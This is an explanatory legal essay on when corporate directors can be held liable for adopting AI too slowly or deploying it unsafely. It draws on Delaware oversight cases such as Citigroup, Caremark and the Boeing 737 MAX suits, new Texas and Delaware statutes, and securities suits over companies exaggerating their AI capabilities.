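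Shareholders can fail to hold directors liable even after heavy losses, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) shows. Citigroup had about $55 billion at stake in securities tied to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, and it reported a loss of $9.83 billion for the last quarter of 2007. Shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored warnings, including a 2005 column in which the economist Paul Krugman saw signs of a housing bubble. Most of the warnings were public statements about the market. The court dismissed the claim because it found that the shareholders, though they alleged a failure of oversight, were trying to hold the directors liable for business decisions that had turned out badly.

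Citigroup's shareholders complained that their board took too much risk, and Larkfield's shareholder would complain that hers took too little, but the court's reasoning covers both. It held that choosing between risk and return is central to directors' business judgment, and that people who know how a decision turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable the result was. Quoting an earlier Delaware opinion, it added that directors are not liable even for a decision a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Articles about how quickly competitors are adopting AI would probably not help Larkfield's shareholder any more than Krugman's column helped Citigroup's.

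The court remarked that the outcome might have been different if the shareholders had made specific allegations about each director rather than about the board as a group. But Richards, Layton & Finger, the Delaware law firm that had represented Citigroup, thought this left very little room for a better-prepared case. Its *In re Citigroup* (2009) called the decision both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance.

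Larkfield's shareholder might add a claim for waste, which requires a bargain so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would have accepted it. The only claim that survived in Citigroup was a waste claim over a multimillion-dollar package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince. But a company gives away no assets by waiting. Larkfield still owns its assistant and can sell it in six months.

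Larkfield's exculpation clause would defeat any claim of gross negligence. Vick explains that when a company has such a clause, Delaware courts consistently dismiss claims that show only a breach of the duty of care. The clause would not bar a claim of bad faith, but in Citigroup the court required specific facts showing that directors knew, or in the circumstances must have known, that their conduct was legally improper. The clause also would not bar a request for a court order to launch, but the Cubs' shareholder asked for an order to install lights and lost for the same reasons he lost on damages.

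The clause does not protect Larkfield's chief executive in a derivative suit, so the shareholder could try suing her instead, perhaps for never telling the board that a rival was about to launch. But the board would still decide whether to sue her, unless the shareholder could disqualify at least five directors.

### Boards that never considered AI

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but in *Aronson* the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that it does not apply where directors have abdicated their functions or failed to act without making a conscious decision. The rule therefore protects a board that discusses AI for an hour and rejects it, but not one that has never discussed it. Open Casebook's *Stone v. Ritter*, a teaching edition of a later Delaware case, notes that the *Aronson* passage might have worried directors for a long time.

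Losing the presumption does not make directors liable. The shareholder still has to prove that they breached a duty, and not thinking about AI is carelessness, which the exculpation clause covers. She would have to prove bad faith by showing that the directors knew they had a duty to look into AI and chose to ignore it. Suppose Larkfield's general counsel had told the directors three times that they were obliged to review the company's AI plans, and they had agreed each time but never held the review. Her case would then be much stronger than if AI had simply never been on the board's agenda.

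Some advisers think inattention to AI alone could be enough to make directors liable. Bafus and colleagues suggest that it could breach both a board's oversight duties and its duty to be informed. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* says that overseeing AI requires understanding how both the company and its competitors use it. If courts adopted that view, a board could not safely ignore competitors' progress with AI.

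*Citigroup* is a serious obstacle to this theory. The court distinguished failing to notice employees breaking the law, the usual basis for oversight claims, from failing to see the extent of a business risk. Directors have occasionally been found liable for doing nothing, but the best-known examples involve theft, which is very different from losing customers to a company with better software. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), a New Jersey director was held liable for failing to stop officers from taking money that the company held in trust.

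### Saying that shareholders do not matter

Directors who choose to go slowly face more legal risk if they say they do not care about shareholders' returns. The classic case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million, including nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends, build a larger plant with its own smelter, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which would give up at least $48 million in a year. The shareholders who sued pointed to his stated ambition to employ more men and spread the benefits of his industrial system as widely as possible. His testimony gave the court the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. Kawaguchi's article on the case cites the law professor M. Todd Henderson, who ranked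 that testimony "among the worst" ever given by a corporate defendant.

The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it with another. It ordered a dividend of about $19.3 million but refused to block the expansion, because "the judges are not business experts" and plans must often look far ahead. Even after that testimony, Ford kept control over how much to build and how fast. This part of the case most resembles a decision about when to launch AI.

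Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view of corporate purpose in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a mostly free classified ads website in which eBay owned a minority stake. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill that in effect stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. They said the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge admired their wish to serve communities but cancelled the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

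The decision in eBay v. Newmark is less threatening to a cautious board than that phrase suggests. Delaware courts examine poison pills more strictly than ordinary business decisions, so craigslist's directors had to prove that theirs was reasonable. The judge noted that under the business judgment rule he would not question a rational view that treating workers well, giving to charity or maintaining a particular culture would eventually benefit shareholders. eBay had not asked him to make craigslist charge for more ads.

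Wrigley's alleged indifference to profit looks much like Newmark's, yet Wrigley won. The Illinois court was willing to think of a business reason for him. The Delaware judge expected the directors to prove theirs, and after a trial he concluded that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. A modern Delaware court would probably treat a decision to delay AI more like Wrigley's refusal to install floodlights, but a judge would find it harder to supply a business reason if the directors had publicly rejected every one.

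Delaware's judges have also become blunter about putting shareholders first. Lipton (2025), in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, reads their language as a kind of plea, meant to make clear that corporate law cannot control what companies do to society and that outside regulation must. On that theory, regulators, fines and lost business are supposed to make harming customers expensive. That fits Weiss's point that directors can protect the public as a means to long-term shareholder value.

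### Two sets of minutes

Both of the following invented minutes record the same decision at Larkfield, a six-month delay for more tests on messages about small children. Here are the safer ones:

> The directors received the safety memo and the sales forecast five days before the meeting. Sales expects to lose about 40 clinic contracts because of the delay. The board considered launching for adults only, but was told that clinics cannot reliably separate adults' messages from the rest. It concluded that one serious injury could lose the company more contracts than the delay, and voted 7 to 2 to wait. It will review the decision in three months.

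These are the exposed ones:

> The chair said that Larkfield owes more to children than to its shareholders and that waiting is right even if the company never wins the business back. All the directors agreed. Nobody asked for the sales forecast. The board will launch when it feels comfortable.

A shareholder has almost no grounds for a claim against the first board, because the directors read the evidence, considered an alternative and gave a reason connected to the company's value. If the sales forecast proves far too low, the directors will have made an honest mistake.

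She has two arguments against the second board. The board's failure to ask for the forecast suggests gross negligence, which the exculpation clause covers. The chair's statement is more dangerous because it could support a claim of bad faith, which the clause does not cover. In Citigroup, the court listed intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests as a form of bad faith. All nine directors endorsed the statement, so she could also argue that asking them to sue would be futile.

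She could still lose. A judge might find a business reason for the delay, as the Illinois court did for Wrigley, and she would have to prove that an earlier launch would have made money even after the company paid for any injuries. Neither *Dodge* nor *eBay* ended with directors paying damages. The practical risk for the second board is that a suit survives an early motion to dismiss and becomes expensive enough to settle.

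Better wording would not protect directors who did not mean what they said. The craigslist directors defended their poison pill as a way to protect corporate culture, and the judge didn't believe them. Larkfield's second board would need to ask for the forecast and think about it, which would take perhaps an hour.

### New statutes in Delaware and Texas

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, changes little for a board accused of adopting AI too slowly. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the bill bars damages and court orders against qualifying transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. A decision to postpone AI usually involves no such transaction. The bill's limits on shareholders' access to company records matter more. A shareholder with a proper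 purpose can still ask for formal board minutes, but will find it harder to get the emails in which directors gave their real reasons.

The Texas Legislature went further in *S.B. No. 29* (2025), which wrote a version of the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and for others that opt in. It presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and lawfully when "taking or declining to take any action". A shareholder who rebuts one of these presumptions must also prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

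The Texas standard also covers omissions, so it largely protects boards that never considered AI, which *Aronson* did not. Their neglect would have to amount to something like intentional misconduct before they were liable. The statute also protects officers, and it applies even if the charter has no exculpation clause. A director who openly rejected shareholders' interests might still be liable if a court counted that as intentional misconduct.

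Texas also lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, although several can combine their holdings. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of stock. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, argues that the threshold shields insiders from almost all shareholder suits. Renta is mainly concerned with insiders who harm their companies, but the threshold would also stop most shareholders from suing over a board's slowness or recklessness with AI.

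### Canada's stricter standard

Canadian directors are more exposed than Delaware directors to liability for simple inattention. They must act with the care of a reasonably prudent person, whereas Delaware directors are liable only for gross negligence, and the Canada Business Corporations Act does not let a company's articles excuse a breach. *Can a Board of Directors Breach their Duties by Ignoring AI?*, from Lawson Lundell, a Canadian law firm whose litigators defend directors, answers "increasingly yes". The firm points out that the standard of prudence changes over time, and that courts will look at voluntary codes and industry guidance when judging a board's conduct. Canada has its own business judgment rule, which protects informed, good-faith decisions, so a board that studied AI and chose to wait should be safe there too. The firm cites no case in which a Canadian court has held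 directors liable for ignoring AI.

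## Can directors be held liable for deploying AI unsafely?

Directors can be liable for an unsafe deployment if they made no real effort to monitor safety, consciously ignored a warning that called for action, or knowingly let the company break the law. Misjudging a risk is not enough, and neither is gross negligence if the company has an exculpation clause. No Delaware court appears to have applied these rules to AI as of December 2026, so the best guidance comes from cases about food safety, aircraft safety and privacy.

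### What an oversight claim requires

Oversight claims are named after *In re Caremark International* (1996), in which Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system that informs them of serious legal and compliance risks. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, Chancellor Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

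In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable for failing to oversee the company if they never put any reporting system in place, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their duty, and the court treated that knowing failure as disloyalty.

Courts used to dismiss almost all oversight claims at an early stage. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier for such claims to survive a motion to dismiss. The case arose from a listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell Creameries ice cream.

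Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, meaning so central to the business that the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The Delaware Supreme Court inferred bad faith largely because no board committee dealt with safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and no minutes suggested that the directors regularly discussed it. Nothing indicated that managers had passed on the warning signs they had seen.

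Patient safety is probably mission critical for Larkfield too, because its assistant tells sick people how long they can wait. If the safety team's memo had reached only the chief executive, and nobody had asked the team to report to the board, a shareholder could bring a missing-system claim. But the directors received the memo, so the shareholder would have to argue that they ignored a warning.

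### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors have faced both kinds of claim, in two suits before the same judge. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft tended to pitch up because of where its engines sat, so Boeing had added software to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. In both crashes, the software forced the plane down. These crashes are about as close to an AI accident as Delaware's oversight cases come, because an automated system acted on bad input and its users did not understand it.

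*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let the shareholders' claims against the directors proceed. The decision addressed only whether the facts alleged would support liability, not whether they were true. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. From the 737 MAX's development until regulators grounded it in 2019, the Audit Committee, which handled risk, never mentioned "safety" in connection with the aircraft. Boeing's own analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the plane's software, but nothing showed that managers had told the board.

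The first crash was a warning that Boeing's directors could read about in the newspapers, even without an internal reporting system. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited about a week to write to the board and then assured it that the fleet was safe. The directors did not press him. In February 2019 they formally resolved to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate. A second plane crashed the next month.

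Shareholders usually have to ask a judge to infer bad faith, but here the directors' own statements were direct evidence. After the second crash one of them, Arthur Collins, suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device company, had begun with product safety. Another director, David Calhoun, told the press that the board had met within 24 hours of the first crash to consider grounding the aircraft. That was untrue, and Zurn thought it showed that at least Calhoun knew what the board should have done.

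She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, even though they knew more than the directors did, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of deciding whether to sue the officers. For the same reason, if Larkfield's chief executive hid the memo, the directors she had deceived would normally decide whether to sue her.

The case settled for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. The company also created an Aerospace Safety Committee and agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

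### Boeing and the missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX as the plane climbed past 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not replaced the bolts or recorded their removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited Boeing and reported 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

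By then Boeing had an elaborate reporting system. Directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. But having the system did not decide the case on its own, because the shareholders were not alleging that one was missing. They alleged that the directors had ignored "dozens" of warnings in its reports, and they filled 95 pages of their complaint with examples. Zurn held that none of these showed bad faith, for several reasons:

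- **Many concerned business risk.** The board knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic and that suppliers were delivering defective parts. Neither fact meant that Boeing was breaking the law.
- **Some were too vague.** Reports mentioned FAA letters and compliance actions, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what these were about.
- **Some had no connection with the accident.** Debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools may be dangerous, but nobody alleged that they caused the door plug to come off.
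- **Managers were already working on others.** Employees kept certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and reports from 2023 admitted that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The directors could still believe in good faith that managers were dealing with it.

The shareholders also claimed that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. This part of the case most resembles a decision about how fast to deploy AI. Zurn replied that production targets are business decisions, that the shareholders did not claim the targets themselves broke the law, and that Boeing had delayed increases when problems arose.

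She contrasted this with *In re Massey Energy* (2011), in which shareholders alleged that a mining company's chief executive had knowingly broken safety laws to cut costs. Oversight claims cover a range of wrongs, and the most extreme is when directors deliberately cause a company to break the law for profit.

In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read the ruling as a return to a stricter approach after some years in which more claims survived. All three are partners in a law firm that advises companies. They note that the facts helped the board, because it had spent years overhauling safety and the accident, though dramatic, hurt few people.

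Directors could not safely respond to this ruling by asking for less information. The vague report gave the shareholders nothing to use, but a board that hears nothing about safety invites a claim that it had no reporting system, like the one Boeing's directors faced in 2021. Directors are safest when they receive detailed reports and record a response to each serious problem, even if the response does not work.

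### The trials of Meta's and Blue Bell's directors

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the first oversight claim to reach trial did so nearly three decades after *Caremark*, in a suit against Meta's directors and officers. Shareholders alleged that the defendants had failed to make the company, then called Facebook, obey a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order on user privacy. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the order. The shareholders wanted Mark Zuckerberg and the other defendants to personally reimburse the company for $8 billion.

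The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) shows that the case took more than seven years to settle. A shareholder filed the first complaint in April 2018, and the court refused to dismiss the main claims in May 2023. The shareholders' lawyers questioned 26 fact witnesses under oath, and four day-long mediations failed. The trial opened on 16 July 2025. The next morning, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, the two sides accepted a mediator's proposal to settle.

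The settlement included $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought, and changes to Meta's policies on whistleblowers, conflicts of interest and insider trading. The defendants denied all wrongdoing. The court approved the deal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the defendants had acted in bad faith.

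The case against Blue Bell's directors and officers went to trial in February 2026, and the trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports testimony that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published on 2 April before any ruling, called a victory for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about how the company monitored warnings had troubled the court.

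Trials like this are rare partly because insurers have often paid to settle oversight claims. Blue Bell, however, went to trial without directors and officers (D&O) insurance, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) explains. Directors with a good policy may therefore never face a verdict or pay much themselves, though they may spend years answering questions.

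### Suits over how companies trained their AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI. *Operational AI Washing*, by Akerman lawyers in Law360, reached much the same conclusion, and there appears to have been no such decision since.

Suits in other courts have focused on copyright and privacy. On 14 August 2026 Phil Rosen, an Apple shareholder, sued 14 of the company's current and former directors and officers in a federal court in California. His lawyers' *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Bottini & Bottini, 2026) alleges that they knowingly adopted an unlawful plan to build Apple's AI from material the company had no right to use, including YouTube videos, recordings of people's voices and Books3, a dataset of about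 196,640 pirated books. Rosen says that lawsuits against other AI companies and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement were "blazing red flags". He also challenges Apple's $45 billion in share buybacks, which he says were made at inflated prices, according to Daily Journal's *Apple investor sues board over alleged AI piracy, stock buybacks* (2026).

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) counts the suit against Cook as the fifth derivative suit of its kind in the United States, after others involving Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a similar suit against the directors of Google's parent company.

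Rosen's complaint contains only allegations, and it does not allege that Apple's AI injured a user. A Delaware judge might also give little weight to lawsuits against other companies, as the *Citigroup* court did to newspaper columns. Two copyright class actions against Apple itself, filed in September 2025 and April 2026, are better evidence of what the directors knew, but only from those dates onward.

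Apple, however, is a California corporation, and California lets companies protect directors less than Delaware does. A California company's exculpation clause cannot cover reckless disregard of a risk of serious injury to the company, or "an unexcused pattern of inattention" that amounts to abandoning the job. Directors of a California corporation who never asked about AI safety could therefore owe damages even if a court did not find that they knew they were failing in their duty.

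### Unsafe but lawful deployment

If Larkfield's board reads the memo, hears from the sales team and launches anyway, and a baby then suffers a lasting injury, the memo looks like a strong warning because the directors saw it, it was specific, and it concerned the kind of patient who was hurt. But launching may have been legal, which would weaken the shareholder's case. Larkfield's lawyers would need to check whether the assistant counts as a medical device that requires a regulator's approval. If it does not, and no other law required the extra tests, the board weighed a danger against a commercial gain, and courts normally treat that as business judgment.

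In her 2026 opinion, Zurn quoted an earlier decision in which the judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he or she could imagine an extreme case that might. The earlier decision concerned a company's defenses against criminals. A board that spent too little on protecting an AI model from thieves would probably receive the same deference, unless a law required more.

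The boundary is less clear when people's safety is at stake. Zurn also wrote that a warning must show that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a grave but lawful danger. In 2021 she described a board's duty to monitor mission-critical safety without tying it to any particular legal violation. A missing-system claim may therefore succeed if directors never tried to find out whether the company's AI was safe, even if the AI broke no rule. An ignored-warnings claim would be much harder to win. But Boeing and Blue Bell both worked in heavily regulated industries, so neither case shows what would happen to a company with few safety rules to break.

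Even if no law regulated AI, directors could be liable if they launched a system for a reason other than the company's good, or believed that launching it would harm the company. Ordinary haste would not be disloyal, but Larkfield's directors would be disloyal if they privately agreed that the injuries would ruin the company and launched anyway, hoping to sell their own shares before anyone noticed.

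### How safety statutes could change the result

A statute that required tests on children's messages before launch would make the shareholder's case much stronger, even with the same memo and injury. Directors who knew about the requirement and launched anyway would have chosen to break the law for profit, and neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects that choice.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known American statutes on AI safety, are aimed at developers of the most powerful models, so Larkfield would fall outside them. They deal largely with safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents, and do not set a general standard for how safe a product must be. If a developer has a legal duty to follow its published plan, dropping a promised test to beat a rival becomes a violation. The developer can reduce that exposure by promising less.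 Reports to regulators could also help shareholders suing directors by providing a record of what the company knew, but the shareholders would still need to show that the information reached the board.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more companies, including foreign ones whose systems affect the EU market. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) explains that the Act does not regulate boards directly. The Act requires documentation, human oversight and advance risk assessment, especially for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and lending. Directors are exposed indirectly, because they approve and supervise systems that the company may lawfully use only if it meets these requirements.

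Montagnani and Passador worry that paperwork could replace judgment, letting directors prove they supervised a system they never understood. The second Boeing ruling gives this concern some support, because records of training and corrective plans helped protect the directors even though incorrect certifications had not meaningfully declined.

As that example shows, a violation does not make directors liable unless they acted in bad faith. Their response after learning of it matters more. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), which Yim and colleagues contrast with the Boeing case, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim against directors of Regions Bank to proceed. The directors had responded to the bank's illegal practices, but they let the practices continue for a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the revenue. The court thought this could support an inference of bad faith.

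That distinction would matter to a company racing a rival. If Larkfield discovered after launch that it had missed a required test and promptly began it, its directors would resemble Boeing's in the second case. If the directors instead decided to put off the test until Larkfield had won the rival's customers, they would resemble the bank's directors.

### Harm to shareholders' other investments

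An oversight claim compensates the company, so it is of little use when a dangerous product makes money for its maker and the losses fall on others. Many shareholders still bear part of those losses. If a pension fund owns shares in both Larkfield and the insurer that will pay for the injured baby's care, an early launch could raise the value of its Larkfield shares and still leave the fund poorer overall.

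James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this into a legal claim. He argued that because most investors spread their money across the whole market, directors owe them duties as diversified investors and must consider how a decision affects the economy. He accused Meta's board of raising profits at the expense of teenagers' mental health and of political life. He also argued that directors with most of their wealth in Meta shares had a conflict of interest, which would have required them to prove in court that their decisions were fair. If the law did not already recognize a duty to diversified investors, he proposed trying it on companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

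Laster (2024), in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, dismissed McRitchie's suit. He held that Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, an approach American courts have taken since the early nineteenth century. Laster wrote that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", the costs that a business imposes on people outside it, and that legislatures can address these by banning or taxing an activity. McRitchie's rule would have required judges to decide whether directors with large shareholdings had harmed the economy.

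The decision limits cautious directors as well as their critics. Larkfield's board could not justify a delay by saying that most of its shareholders also own shares in insurers and hospitals. It would need a reason connected to Larkfield's own value.

Laster did leave companies a way to adopt McRitchie's idea voluntarily, because Delaware lets a company's charter redefine its directors' duties. Larkfield's shareholders could not make that change alone, since the board has to propose a charter amendment before they can vote on it.

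## Investor suits over exaggerated claims about AI

Investors often pay more for a company that seems to be good at AI. In 2026 the footwear company Allbirds said it would leave the shoe business for AI infrastructure and rename itself NewBird AI. Its share price rose more than 580% in one trading day, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), an article by three lawyers who represent investors. A company that has fallen behind can try for a similar rise by claiming to have AI it does not have. Investors who find out can bring a securities class action for AI-washing.

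### How lawyers build a case

Investors' lawyers need a false statement, an event that exposes it and a fall in the share price. The people who bought shares between the statement and its exposure make up the class, so lawyers call that time the class period. It can be very short. On 27 January 2026 Richtech Robotics issued a press release about a partnership with Microsoft, and two days later an article reported that Microsoft denied having one. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, takes these dates from the investors' complaint.

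Innodata, a data engineering company, allegedly exaggerated its AI expertise for almost five years. David D'Agostino, an investor, said that it had advertised this expertise while supplying human labor to companies that did the real AI work. On 15 February 2024, Innodata's shares fell more than 30% after Wolfpack Research called the company's AI "smoke and mirrors" in a report (Law360, 2024). D'Agostino sued six days later (Bloomberg Law, *Innodata Investor Sues Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings, Services*, 2024).

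The Wolfpack report was the alleged corrective disclosure, the event that reveals the truth to the market. Investors need one to show that the falsehood caused their loss, rather than, for example, a rise in interest rates.

Wolfpack is a short seller, which means it borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Short sellers therefore profit when their own reports drive a price down. *Coming Up Short* (Schneider, 2024) explains that investors' lawyers like these reports because they claim to reveal bad news and usually make the price fall, but that the people who write them have a motive to manipulate the market. In *Defeo v. IonQ Inc* (Agee, 2025), a federal appeals court found that a short seller's report on IonQ, a quantum computing company, had not plausibly revealed the truth to the market. In June 2026 a jury convicted the short seller Andrew Left of securities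 fraud for trading against the positions he gave the public. Companies can now cite the ruling and the conviction when they challenge a suit that rests on a short seller's report.

Before they can demand the company's internal documents, investors also need facts about what the executives knew, so their lawyers look for former employees, who usually appear in the complaint as unnamed witnesses. GigaCloud, an e-commerce company, said that it used "complex AI software", but former staff said that it relied on manual computations and 100 IT employees. A New York judge let that claim proceed in January 2025. In a suit against Tesla, a witness said that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew that Elon Musk's statements were exaggerated, but the judge found this too vague. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) describes both rulings.

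D'Agostino alleged that Innodata had no AI at all, but his own witnesses, who were former employees, weakened his case by admitting that the company had at least one working AI product. Judge Jamel Semper dismissed the suit on 27 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026) reports, and gave D'Agostino a chance to rewrite it. The judge found D'Agostino's case for falsity, scienter and loss causation inadequate, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). A narrower allegation, such as that one named product did less than Innodata said, might have been harder to rebut.

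### Where cases fail

Vague optimism is the easiest kind of statement to defend because courts call it puffery and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In a suit against the lending platform Upstart, a judge held that investors could not sue over claims that its AI was "magical" and would "shine" in risky times, Mealey's (2023) reports. But they could sue over the claim that its model would approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems in such times, because that claim could be checked. Defense lawyers writing in Law360 warn that puffery stops being a defense when an executive combines optimism with specific numbers.

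So Larkfield's chief executive could call the company's AI assistant a leap forward for worried parents without much risk. If she said that nurses never need to correct its answers, while they were correcting one in five, she would be making a factual claim that investors could test.

Predictions are also hard to sue over because of the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Vicor, which sells a product for AI, was sued over statements about an agreement with a large existing customer. A California judge read the statements as expectations rather than assurances of a concrete deal, and found too little evidence of scienter. The judge in the Tesla case dismissed it partly on similar grounds, according to Daily Journal.

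A claim over a definite statement about the present can still fail if investors cannot show that the statement was false. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had called its self-driving cars "safer than a human driver". The investors argued that the cars drove erratically, but they did not say whether people drive any better, so the judge dismissed the claim. The judge also dismissed a claim over the phrase "fully driverless", because the companies had consistently explained that it meant no safety driver in the car and had disclosed that remote operators helped. But the judge allowed a claim over the Cruise chief executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because an investor could take that to mean no human input at all.

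Some investors sue over a company's risk warnings rather than its positive claims about AI. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, allegedly kept describing problems with its AI platform as possibilities after they had begun. Such suits may now be harder to bring in New York, where in May 2026 the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the clothing retailer Gap. The court held that a warning about an industry-wide risk does not necessarily imply that the risk has yet to materialize. That reasoning would apply more readily to a warning that customers may be slow to adopt a new tool than to a warning about one specific defect.

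Judges have applied existing securities fraud rules to these suits. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, conclude that suits survive only if investors identify a specific, checkable statement about present conditions and internal facts from the same time that contradict it. They practice at a large corporate law firm, but the rulings on GigaCloud and Innodata fit their account.

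### Upstart's two suits

Upstart's AI assesses borrowers' credit risk for banks. The company's market value fell about 95% from a peak of $30.3 billion. Investors sued in May 2022, alleging that the model could not cope with economic changes such as rising interest rates. They also alleged that Upstart had hidden that, as a result, fewer applications were turning into loans and the company would probably have to fund some loans itself. They later added that the platform needed manual work although Upstart had described it as fully automated.

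Judge Algenon Marbley let part of the investors' suit against Upstart proceed in September 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023) reports that he dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor that had sold all its Upstart shares. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, he certified the class in March 2025, which allows one case to decide the claims of everyone who bought during the class period. The investors filed a new version of their complaint in September 2025, more than three years after the first.

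In April 2026 another investor, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart over a newer system called Model 22. He says it overreacted to bad economic news and turned away too many borrowers, which reduced Upstart's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). Shareholders have now sued over Upstart's AI responding both too little and too much to the economy. In both cases, they allege that Upstart told them its AI worked better than it did.

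### A pitch deck in the present tense

A start-up's shares have no public price that could fall on bad news, but its investors can sue for ordinary fraud under state law. On 24 April 2026, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for one such investor without a trial in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (McCormick, 2026).

Kevin Kulak lent $250,000 in the autumn of 2020 to Movado PT Technologies, whose only product was a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. The loans were supposed to turn into shares. That June, the founders, Itzik On and his sister Keren-Or, had sent him a presentation describing an app that watched people exercise, tracked their posture and worked as a "fully autonomous exercise coach". Keren-Or admitted under oath that Movado had no working product at the time and called the platform a "vision".

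The Ons argued that their statements were forward-looking. McCormick pointed out that the presentation described the app in the present tense and never called it a work in progress. Itzik, the company's president and chairman, said he was "not a technical person". McCormick found him reckless anyway, because a reasonable person would have found out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars. Directors can usually rely in good faith on what their experts report, but Itzik was personally selling the product.

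Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) presents the decision as a warning that Delaware courts will not always treat inflated AI claims as puffery. But the case was unusually easy because the Ons had been without a lawyer since March 2024 and had failed to preserve evidence, and one of them had conceded the main facts. An investor would have much more trouble winning against a start-up whose product only partly works and whose disclaimer is carefully written.

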